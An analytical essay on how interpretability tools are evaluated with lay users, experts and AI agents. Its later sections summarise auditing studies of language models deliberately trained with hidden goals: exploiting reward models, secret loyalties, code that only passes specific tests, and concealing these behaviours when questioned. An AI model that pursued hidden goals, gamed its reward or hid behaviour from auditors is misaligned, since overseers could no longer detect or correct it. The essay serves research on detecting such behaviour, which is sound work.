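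PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. Guessing would average 3.25. But no one took the test beforehand and every group had a tool, so the scores don't show how much either group learned. Most participants already used generative AI several times a week.

| Analysis | PatchLens score minus Transformer Explainer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
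| Main analysis | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without the question about weights | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Without one very easy question | −1.13 | −2.65 to 0.39 |
| Adjusted for two differences between the groups | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With six excluded participants restored | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

Transformer Explainer is ahead of PatchLens in every version of the analysis, but every interval includes zero. The main interval runs from a PatchLens advantage of about a third of a question to a Transformer Explainer advantage of almost three questions, so the result is compatible with the two tools being equally good or with PatchLens being clearly worse.

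The question about weights may have been unfair to PatchLens. It asked what changes inside a model when a user includes three labelled film reviews in a prompt. The correct answer is that the model uses the reviews as input and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights" but the guided part of PatchLens does not, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea and been put off by the wording. However, this question accounts for only a quarter of the gap.

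The groups also differed before they started, despite random assignment. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The PatchLens group had seen more about AI in the media and used generative AI somewhat more often. The exclusions mattered more. Restoring all six excluded participants more than halves the gap, although there were good reasons to remove them. Four had changed their answers about their AI background until they passed the screening survey.

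### How many people would settle it?

The study was large enough to detect a true difference of 2.20 questions 80% of the time. The observed difference was only 1.22. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a difference 2.20/1.22 = 1.8 times smaller takes 1.8², or about 3.25, times as many people:

61 × (2.20/1.22)² ≈ 198

About 200 participants would therefore be enough if the true difference is 1.22. Lincroft's team paid $12 each, so 200 participants would cost about $2,400 before the recruitment platform's fees. That low cost is one advantage of lay participants.

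However, 1.22 is an uncertain estimate. If the true gap were 0.54, as in the analysis that restored all the excluded participants, the study would need about 1,000 people by the same calculation. A gap that small might not matter to a teacher choosing between the tools, so a team planning a larger study should first decide how large a gap would change its mind.

### What participants did, and where they got stuck

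The groups differed much more in their behavior than in their scores. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, including extended examples, while Transformer Explainer users ran 27. All but one of those 27 only added words to the tool's default sentence.

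Many PatchLens users reused the form of a tutorial question with new content. One tutorial prompt, about a favourite colour, was meant to show that the model has access only to the current text. One participant changed it to a favourite kind of pet. Another adapted an exercise on false arithmetic and wrote that cats are made up of small mice, to see what the model would output about dogs.

The design of PatchLens encouraged this experimenting, so curiosity may not be the only reason for it. Each unit of the tutorial suggested a prompt for users to write themselves, and the tool shows nothing until someone runs a prompt. Transformer Explainer displays its default sentence straight away, and nine of its users never ran anything else. The counts show that lay people will experiment when a tool shows them how, but not whether they learned more by experimenting or could now reach a general conclusion,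 which the workshop students could not do.

PatchLens users also found their session less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 8 for the other group. In a random pair with one person from each group, the PatchLens user is more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one, by 38 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 61). Differences in usability, engagement and ease of following the explanations were unclear. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, and both it and Transformer Explainer fell below the benchmark of 68. PatchLens scored higher than it had in the pilot, but the redesign may not be the reason, because the pilot had different participants and an instructor.

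Written comments suggest that the two groups struggled with different things.

| Difficulty mentioned | PatchLens users | Transformer Explainer users |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or carrying out an action | 34% | 10% |
| Understanding what rows, layers, cells or values mean | 38% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Saying outright that they were confused | 6% | 34% |

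Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users had trouble with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users had trouble with the material. The first and third rows support this. The second row complicates it, because someone who does not know what a layer in the grid represents has trouble with both. The comments averaged only about fifteen words, and the two researchers who sorted them initially agreed less often than is usually acceptable, then settled their differences by discussion. The percentages are useful for deciding what the team should fix next, but they are weak evidence about what makes language models hard to understand.

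Both groups rated their understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer. But PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly, while Transformer Explainer users answered 67% correctly. Comparing the tools by self-ratings alone would therefore have put PatchLens slightly ahead. When the researchers put ratings and test results on the same scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their results on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on only one. This does not prove that PatchLens makes people overconfident, because treating a rating of 3 as equal to 50% accuracy is arbitrary.

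### Does PatchLens support the objection?

A defender of the objection can point out that the team revised PatchLens after two rounds of contact with users, but it was still not usable enough. Scores on the knowledge test did not clearly distinguish it from a teaching tool without interventions. A third of its users had trouble operating it, so their scores partly reflect difficulty with the controls. A funder who used the test to judge teaching with interpretability tools in general would have learned mostly about PatchLens's grid.

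But people with no formal AI background ran the logit lens on a model with 70 billion parameters, and most of them went on to try their own prompts, so the strict version of the premise is false. The difficulties also changed as the tool did. In the workshop, they included writing Python, and the team removed the need for that entirely. In the final study, users mostly had trouble with navigation and with understanding the grid. The team could only have learned this from users, because its members already knew how to read the grid. Transformer Explainer, which was designed for beginners from the start, also missed the usability benchmark, so a low score does not show that the techniques themselves are too hard for lay people.

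A null result from a rough tool is weak evidence, so the controlled study was worth running mainly for the prompts and complaints it recorded. These would have been useful even without a comparison group, and a much smaller formative study could have collected many of them.

None of this shows that a lay person could use PatchLens to find a fault in a model. The workshop suggests that finding one would be harder than learning from the tool, since an auditor has to show that a behaviour is general.

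### A dashboard that hides the machinery

PatchLens shows users the model's layers and lets them work out what is happening. TalkTuner, the tool presented in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), hides the layers and activations. Instead, a panel beside the chatbot uses bars to show how the model appears to represent the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

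The bars come from linear probes trained on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chat model. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations while playing different kinds of users, then trained the probes to tell these users apart. A person can also click to fix an attribute, such as setting gender to male. The tool then adds *Nv* to each activation, where *v* is a direction associated with that attribute and *N* sets the strength. The chatbot then answers again.

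The controls do change the chatbot's answers. For each attribute, the researchers generated pairs of answers to 30 questions using opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93% to 100% of the time. In one test, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

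Nineteen people then used the plain chatbot, the dashboard without controls and the full dashboard to plan a trip, an outfit and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Nearly half the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his status to low. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. Three participants noticed that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

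Participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chatbot, and rated their wish to see the model's assumptions at 6.11 out of 7. These ratings measure appeal. The study didn't test whether people understood what the bars meant, or whether they could have found the same biases by typing "I am a man" or "I have little money" into an ordinary chatbot. Five participants did say they preferred the controls to writing long prompts.

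The participants were only loosely lay people. Ten of the nineteen had a master's or doctoral degree, sixteen were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as a way to gather reactions to a prototype. The study is good evidence that people can use interpretability methods without seeing how they work, but weaker evidence that the general public could.

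Simple controls also limit what people can ask. TalkTuner's users could explore only the four attributes its designers had chosen. Some wanted a non-binary option, which the designers had tried and removed because the artificial conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Users who see only "male" and "female" can't tell that another option was removed, or why. PatchLens users can investigate any prompt, but they first have to learn to read a grid.

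### When lay participants change the task

Researchers who choose lay participants sometimes have to simplify the task, which may make the result less informative about the tool's real use. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) is one example, although its method, Obj-Disco, falls outside interpretability in the sense used here because it reads a model's outputs and not its internals. Obj-Disco is meant to find out what a model is really rewarded for during fine-tuning. It compares the model's answers at successive stages of training and describes the changes in plain language. In one case, its descriptions indicated that a reward meant to encourage helpfulness also made the model more permissive about discussing illegal acts.

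A trajectory is a series of answers to the same prompt from successive stages of training. A developer would read several to see what training is changing. In one study, fifteen crowd workers scored how well answers met a given objective. The researchers showed them single answers instead of trajectories because of the "cognitive load". The workers' scores correlated at 0.497 with those of the language models that Obj-Disco uses as judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

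The simpler task was a fair check on the judges, which also score one answer at a time. But it did not test whether people can recognise a trend across training, as a developer needs to. Readers who know only that people evaluated the method might assume the evaluation covered this.

In a separate study, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin did show trajectories to twenty crowd workers, who had to pick the objective that best described the trend from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had chosen the examples and 25.5% when the examples were random, about what guessing would give. So at least some lay participants could use trajectories for some tasks. But 39.9% is still low, about what we would expect if workers recognised the right answer a fifth of the time and guessed otherwise. The examples may have been unclear, or the workers may have lacked the background or patience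 to read them. Testing a few developers on the same task would have helped to show which.

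## Can experts be the participants instead?

Researchers who build a tool for experts can test it on experts. If working auditors can't use a browser meant for auditors to find a fault, a lack of background can't explain the failure. This third reply directly challenges the premise about expertise. Several teams have already run tests like this, but the studies are small and rarely compare the tool with a fair alternative.

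### Reading feature labels

The labels people read when they browse SAE features are usually in ordinary English and can be long-winded or vague. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful studies of these labels, proposes structured patterns instead. In its notation, `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact word "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches the names of colours, such as "blue". The parts combine, so `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches a time followed by "p.m."

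The researchers recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 features of GPT-2. Each expert read labels for six different features, three in English and three as patterns. Half of the experts saw the English labels first. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. A high score means the expert could tell what does and doesn't activate the feature. Experts couldn't raise this score just by wanting to please their colleagues.

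Patterns did as well as English or better on 9 of the 12 features. For example, the English label for a feature that responds to "expected to" added that the phrase signals anticipation, so one expert offered, as a near miss, a sentence that only mentioned the phrase. The feature activated strongly on it. English did clearly better on two features. The pattern for days of the week led many experts to write just "Monday", but the feature responds mainly to days within full sentences.

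Nine out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the two formats were equally good, patterns would still do better on at least nine features about 7% of the time by luck. The nine also include any ties. On average, only six people read each label in each format. Boggust and colleagues say they wanted qualitative insight rather than another precise estimate. They also picked features for which both labels were accurate, so the study doesn't show what experts do with a wrong label.

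The survey also doesn't show that participants had to be experts, because no lay people took part. Lay people might have done nearly as well, since the survey took about ten minutes and explained the notation on one page. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a platform that adds AI-written explanations to circuit tracing and other methods. It reports similar comprehension among participants regardless of their experience with language models. Expertise may matter less for reading an explanation than for planning an audit, where the philosophy students in the PatchLens workshop got stuck.

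### Finding a feature

Auditors also have to find the right feature among thousands. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser for this. A user types a concept such as "superhero", sees which layers' SAEs match it best and picks a feature from a map. The user can then test the feature on new text, or strengthen it and watch the model's output change.

Twelve computer science students tried the browser. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. They then rated the tool on ten statements. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with ease of learning rated lowest.

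The study had no baseline, though half the students could have done the same task on Neuronpedia, the public site for browsing features that supplies ConceptViz's feature labels. It collected ratings and comments but didn't count how many students found the right feature. As it stands, the study shows that people who know SAEs liked the tool. Their comments are more useful than their scores. One student wanted the map to separate matching features from the rest more clearly, and another valued seeing passages where a feature's activation and its label disagree. Someone who had never heard of a feature probably couldn't have made either comment.

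### Repairing a vision model

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to repair two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, a word written on an image overrode what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job.

The participants used SemanticLens, a browser tool that ranks SAE features by their contribution to a prediction and has a slider for each feature. At setting *m*, the slider multiplies the feature's activation by 1 + *m*, so −1 switches the feature off and 1 doubles it. In each task, participants first worked with the ranking alone and then got the sliders.

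All eight participants corrected both faults, though one fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without ever recognising what was wrong. On average, they needed 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second.

These results can't show how much the sliders helped. The study only compared the same people before and after they got the sliders, always in that order, so practice could explain part of any improvement. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a 100% success rate leaves no room for one tool to beat another. Both faults were visible in the images, and one participant asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. A repair also only had to change the prediction for one image, and three participants warned that it might not carry over to others.

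Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies an activation, which the interviews revealed but the success rate did not. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to fine-tuning. An auditor with that belief might report that she had repaired the model when she had only altered a single run. Experience in machine learning didn't prevent the mistake, just as it hadn't prevented data scientists from misreading SHAP charts. A study of eight people was enough to show Labarta's team that it should explain the slider better.

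### Searching for a hidden goal

In the CLIP study, the correct answer appeared beside each image, so participants knew from the start which predictions were wrong. Real auditors often lack that help. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that came closer to their situation. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Google DeepMind cites the game as a proxy task that tests understanding rather than a narrow skill.

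Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including SAEs, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the SAEs, so the SAEs may not explain their success. A good search through the data might have been enough. The teams also consisted of different people, and nobody had assigned people to the two kinds of access at random. The fourth team might have failed even with full access, or one of the others might have succeeded without it. Random assignment wouldn't have settled much with only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, that team would still have had a one in four chance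 of being given restricted access.

In a test of SAEs, every auditor would get the weights and the data, and a random half would also get SAEs. The test would also need far more than four teams, or auditors who work alone. The game is still good evidence that experts can uncover a hidden goal when they have every available method. For anyone who wants to know whether audits are possible at all, that matters more than which method led to the discovery.

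### Who counts as an expert?

Few people can take part in such studies, and those who can often work near the tool's makers. In the study of feature labels, the scoring guarded against participants being polite, but not against their sharing the makers' habits. The patterns used in that study borrow from regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text, so technical staff at a technology company may learn them faster than an auditor with legal training would.

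Little has been published on how experts use interpretability methods in their daily work. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) invites interpretability researchers and researchers from other fields to discuss their experiences and difficulties in interviews of 15 to 30 minutes. Three of the four investigators also worked on PatchLens. The interviews don't seem to have produced any published results yet, and the studies that Lincroft and colleagues report in the PatchLens paper are separate and involved non-experts. Any results from the interviews will describe what researchers need but won't show whether a given tool works.

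Another difficulty is that participants may have much more practice with one method than another. Seven of the eight participants in the CLIP study had never changed activations in this way, which researchers call steering. In a comparison between an SAE browser and plain questioning, most auditors would have questioned chatbots for years but used the browser for only twenty minutes. If the browser did worse, the reason might be the tool itself or the auditors' lack of practice with it. Recruiting colleagues of the browser's makers can reverse the bias, because some of them may have used it for months.

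Experts from different fields are also good at different things. Google DeepMind lists the strengths of its own interpretability researchers, such as manipulating a model's internals, pursuing one odd behaviour until they can explain it, and weighing many hypotheses while trying to refute them. Labarta and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a medical model that misclassified an image of a melanoma because someone had laid the word "regular" over it. The feature that contributed most to the error responds to text, which an interpretability researcher would probably spot at once. A dermatologist would be better placed to say whether some other feature corresponds to a real sign of melanoma or only to something that often appears in such photographs. A study that reported one average for both professions could hide that each was catching different faults. If a hospital will have dermatologists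 run its audits, the study should recruit dermatologists, even though they are beginners with SAEs.

### How many experts would a study need?

Researchers usually call a study large enough if it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With two groups of 12, the formula gives 1.14, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 1.2. That is a very large effect. Scores on the PatchLens knowledge test had a standard deviation of about three questions, so 24 people with the same spread could reliably reveal only a gap of about 3.7 questions out of 13.

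If all 24 experts use both the tool and the baseline, researchers can compare each person's two scores. The smallest detectable difference is then about 2.8/√24, or 0.6 after the same correction, but it is now measured in units of the spread of the paired differences. That spread is √(2(1 − *r*)) times the spread of the scores, where *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores. The paired design therefore gains a lot if people who do well with one method tend to do well with the other, and much less if the two scores are unrelated.

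Success rates need more people, because finding or missing a fault tells researchers less than a score does. To detect a rise from success rate *p*₁ to *p*₂, with average *p*, each group needs

[1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. For a rise from 50% to 80%, this comes to 38.5, so the study needs 39 experts per group and 78 in all.

| Design | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
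|---|---|
| Two groups of 12, scores | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 24 people using both methods, unrelated scores (*r* = 0) | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 24 people using both methods, *r* = 0.5 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 24 people using both methods, *r* = 0.8 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Two groups of 12, success or failure | A rise from 50% to about 98% |
| Two groups of 39, success or failure | A rise from 50% to 80% |

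A tool that raised auditors' success rate from 50% to 80% would be a remarkable advance, but a study with two groups of 12 would probably still find no statistically significant effect.

### What the remedies cost

In a crossover design, everyone uses both methods, and researchers randomise the order so that practice doesn't favour either one. Suppose the browser raises an auditor's score by 2 points and practice raises the score in the second session by 1. Auditors who use the browser second will appear to gain 3 points from it, and those who use it first will appear to gain 1. The average is 2, which is the browser's actual effect. With the fixed order used in the CLIP study, the estimate would have been 3.

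But auditors can't unlearn what they learned from the browser. If those who use it first learn something that raises their score by 1 point in the session without it, their apparent gain falls to 0, and the average drops to 1.5. They also can't search twice for the same fault, so the researchers need two models with different faults that are about equally hard to find. Boggust and colleagues handled a small version of this problem by giving each person different features in the two formats, but feature labels are much easier to match for difficulty than hidden goals.

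For success rates, a crossover reduces the number of experts needed more than the number of audits. Detecting the rise from 50% to 80% takes about 42 experts instead of 78 if a person's two results are unrelated. Each expert does two audits, so the total rises from 78 audits to 84. If results tend to agree within a person, the total can fall below 78. Because auditors are so scarce, a team might accept the extra audits if each auditor has time for a second one.

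Training auditors to a set standard addresses unequal practice. Researchers could let auditors practise until they find four of five known features without help, rather than giving everyone twenty minutes. They could set a similar standard for questioning a model. If this training took eight hours on average, 78 experts would spend 624 hours on it before the first real audit. Some would give up or never reach the standard, and the researchers should report how many, because a browser that only a third of auditors can master is a poor choice for most audit teams, however well that third performs.

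Thirteen laboratories could pool six auditors each to supply the 78. Each laboratory would randomly assign half its auditors to the browser, so that one with unusually good auditors would strengthen both groups equally. All the laboratories would have to use the same version of the browser, the same models and the same instructions throughout the study, which is hard to arrange when a team releases a new interface every three months. But pooling would dilute the influence of the makers' own colleagues, who would be at most six of the 78.

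Another design comes from surgery. A surgeon who has done one operation a thousand times may do badly at a new one, so a trial that tells surgeons which operation to perform partly compares how much practice they have had with each. In an expertise-based trial, each surgeon performs only the operation they have mastered, and researchers randomly assign patients to surgeons of one kind or the other. An interpretability version would randomly assign models with planted faults to auditors who work mainly with SAEs or to auditors who work mainly by questioning the models.

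This removes the problem of the twenty-minute beginner, but it makes the effect of each method hard to separate from the effect of the people who chose it. If more persistent researchers tend to take up SAEs, their persistence will make SAEs look more effective than they are. Adding models is also no substitute for adding auditors. If five auditors in each group examine twenty models each, each group produces 100 results, but results from the same auditor resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 100 results carry as much information as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 34, independent ones, which is fewer than the 39 needed.

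An expertise-based trial also requires people who have mastered the tool. The design might suit SAEs or the logit lens, which researchers have used for years, but it doesn't work for a browser released last month, because only its makers have mastered it.

### Which premises survive?

Teams have shown that they can recruit experts as participants, so the second premise doesn't justify postponing all user studies. It is still a reason against some studies with lay participants.

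The first premise, about the pace of change, applies more strongly to large controlled studies. Finding 78 qualified people, training them and coordinating thirteen laboratories would take far longer than paying lay people to spend an hour online, and the tool may change in the meantime.

Using experts also leaves the risk of hasty verdicts. If a tool improved auditors' scores by half a standard deviation, a worthwhile gain, a study with two groups of 12 would miss it nearly four times in five. Readers may take a finding of "no significant difference" more seriously when the participants are experts, because lack of expertise can't explain it, even though the result is no more precise than one from lay people.

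Small formative studies need fewer participants because they look for misunderstandings instead of estimating an average benefit. If half of all experts would misread a slider in the same way, a session with five of them has a 97% chance of including at least one who does. If a fifth would, the chance is 67%. The shortage of experts becomes a problem when a team wants to know whether its tool beats the baseline, which is one reason some researchers now let AI agents play the auditing games.

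## Can AI agents stand in for human users while tools mature?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps and chooses which programs to run. Anthropic began using agents to audit models in 2025, and its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human audits take time and are hard to validate. The agents' audits included the model with the hidden goal, which human teams had already examined.

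Researchers can test a tool on agents in much the same way as on people:

1. They choose a question about a model and make sure they know the answer.
2. They give the question to an agent that has only ordinary access, such as chatting with the model or reading a transcript.
3. They give the same question to a second copy of the agent that also has the tool.
4. They repeat both many times and take the difference in scores as the tool's contribution.

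Two copies of an AI agent start with the same skills, and neither remembers earlier attempts. Comparing them avoids the individual differences and practice effects that force studies with human experts to be so large.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used this design on behaviours that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about the range of random numbers. Natural behaviours come without an answer key, so the team made one by experiment:

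1. Gemma 3 27B answered several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged surprising behaviours and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one.
3. An agent based on the same Claude model edited each prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.
4. The team turned edits into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.
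5. A predictor agent read the original conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Agents with a tool could use it up to five times first.

After the team removed vague and muddled cases, 1,294 claims remained. The three tools were SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation. The table uses the same kind of score as the comparison of SAE probes and linear probes, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

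| Predictor agent | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The team found no gain from varying how often Opus could use each tool and how much output it got, or from having another model spend a night revising the instructions.

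The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the autoencoder, Opus became less accurate on edits that had an effect (from 73% to 63%) and more accurate on edits that didn't (from 74% to 81%), because the descriptions tended to make it predict no effect. For example, in an earlier run, Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, though it had judged correctly without the tool.

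The test excludes activation patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test is also a proxy task, because anyone who can run the model can simply try the edit. Auditors most need interpretability tools when they can't check the answer directly, for instance when they want to find out whether a model privately recognised a test.

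Defenders of interpretability tools often say the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older models only a description of the behaviour, and the models named the cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to dismiss the defence, but they show that claims about suggesting explanations also need a baseline.

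### Searching for planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools on models with planted behaviours. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. In each run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated a model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The design called for 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools, or about 11,600 audits.

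Agents that could only chat with the audited model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. A second model wrote up to 100 openings for a text, and the tool showed the agent how the audited model continued them. When agents had to write the openings themselves, they did no better than with chat alone.

The five interpretability tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs helped agents discover one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But agents discovered it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two tools that used only prompts.

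Sheshadri and colleagues also checked separately whether the tools' output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help an agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was writing code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but agents saw this clue and asked general questions about puzzles. In other cases, agents ignored a useful tool or followed false leads from a noisy one.

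A formative study looks for the same kinds of failure in people. A team that checked only whether the features were informative would have missed these failures, so an agent test is a better substitute for a user study than a formal measure of the output. However, the test still shows only how that agent uses the tool.

### What repeatable tests change

Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in their training data after running many of the audits. Some models had learned to write the user's next message after finishing their own answers. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If the auditors had been human, they would already have known what was hidden in the models, so the team would have needed new auditors.

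This weakens the premise about rapid change. A team that releases a new SAE browser every three months could test every version on the same models without needing 78 auditors each time. Building one set of test cases cost Karvonen's team about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. The team can reuse those cases for any new tool that works on the same model.

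But running agents more times can't make up for having too few behaviours to test. AuditBench has 896 runs per set of tools but only 14 behaviours, so each behaviour accounts for 64 runs. Results for the same behaviour resemble one another, as do results from an auditor who examines many models. If the correlation were 0.3 (an invented figure), the 896 runs would carry only as much information as about 45 independent ones. Testing every tool on the same models recovers some of the lost precision.

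The agents change as well. If a team tests version 1 of its browser with one agent and version 4 with a better one, it also has to test the better agent without the browser, or it may mistake the agent's improvement for the browser's.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave traces of it in unrelated activations. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for instance, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. This doesn't work for Gemma's "xqc" error, because its cause was in the prompt. This difference may be why tools that helped in auditing games didn't help in Karvonen's test.

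The training method also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train the same three harmless habits into small models. One habit was a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and no method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. Models that acquired a habit during a more realistic version of their original training were often among the hardest.

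They then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. An investigating model that relied on activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. But given this result, it is risky to judge a tool on models trained in a single way. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools also varied by type of model, from 51.3% on the easiest to 22.2% on the hardest.

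### Would people gain what agents gain?

No published study seems to have given the same interpretability tool to both people and agents and compared each with a group that had no tool. People and agents have both investigated the model with the hidden goal, but the game with human players didn't isolate the effect of any one tool.

The closest evidence comes from simpler kinds of explanation. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied by model. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five human studies for 14 models. In four of the studies, they compared how people and models ranked the explanations, and in the fifth, they compared how both responded to the cost of following advice. The average rank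 correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

That is moderately encouraging, but three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. With three, a ranking that swaps two neighbours still gives a correlation of 0.5, even if the swapped pair is the tool and the baseline. In the study most like an audit, 70 healthcare professionals used different explanations to improve a model by editing its training data. Average agreement was 0.57, but Claude Opus 4.8, the main predictor in Karvonen's test, scored −0.5, although that estimate was very uncertain. Kenny and colleagues do not expect such tests to replace user testing.

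They also explain when a model's ranking can be trusted. Suppose people score *μ*₁ with a tool and *μ*₂ without it, and the agent's scores differ from theirs by *ε*₁ and *ε*₂. The agent is certain to rank the two conditions as people do if

|*ε*₁ − *ε*₂| < |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

An agent can stand in for people even if it is much better than they are, provided its advantage is about the same in both conditions. Suppose auditors find 50% of faults with an SAE browser and 40% by questioning the model, while an agent that is very good at questioning finds 55% with the browser and 60% by questioning. The agent's advantage is 5 points with the browser and 20 points by questioning. That 15-point difference exceeds the auditors' 10-point gain from the browser, so relying on the agent's results would mean rejecting a browser that helps people.

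Tests with AI agents could also overstate how useful a tool is to people. In Karvonen's test, an agent could request up to 2,400 SAE feature labels for a single claim. An agent can read them all in moments, but a human auditor would probably give up, so a tool that helped the agent might be useless to the auditor.

### Who will use the tools?

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that capable agents could help audit new models before release. If agents are going to do the audits, they are the intended users rather than stand-ins. It then matters less whether a person can operate a slider or read a heatmap, which makes the premise about expertise much weaker.

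In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez also wants an agent to choose and run the tools, but he leaves the final judgement to a person. In his plan, a doctor asks why a medical model suggested a diagnosis, and the system explains in medical terms what happened inside the model. The doctor can then ask the agent to correct the model permanently. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice errors, and would consider it a failure if it made people trust a wrong answer.

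One of Barez's examples shows why this needs testing. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation reveals that the model ignored the flight, and Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A doctor who accepted the jet-lag diagnosis and corrected the model to match could make it more dangerous.

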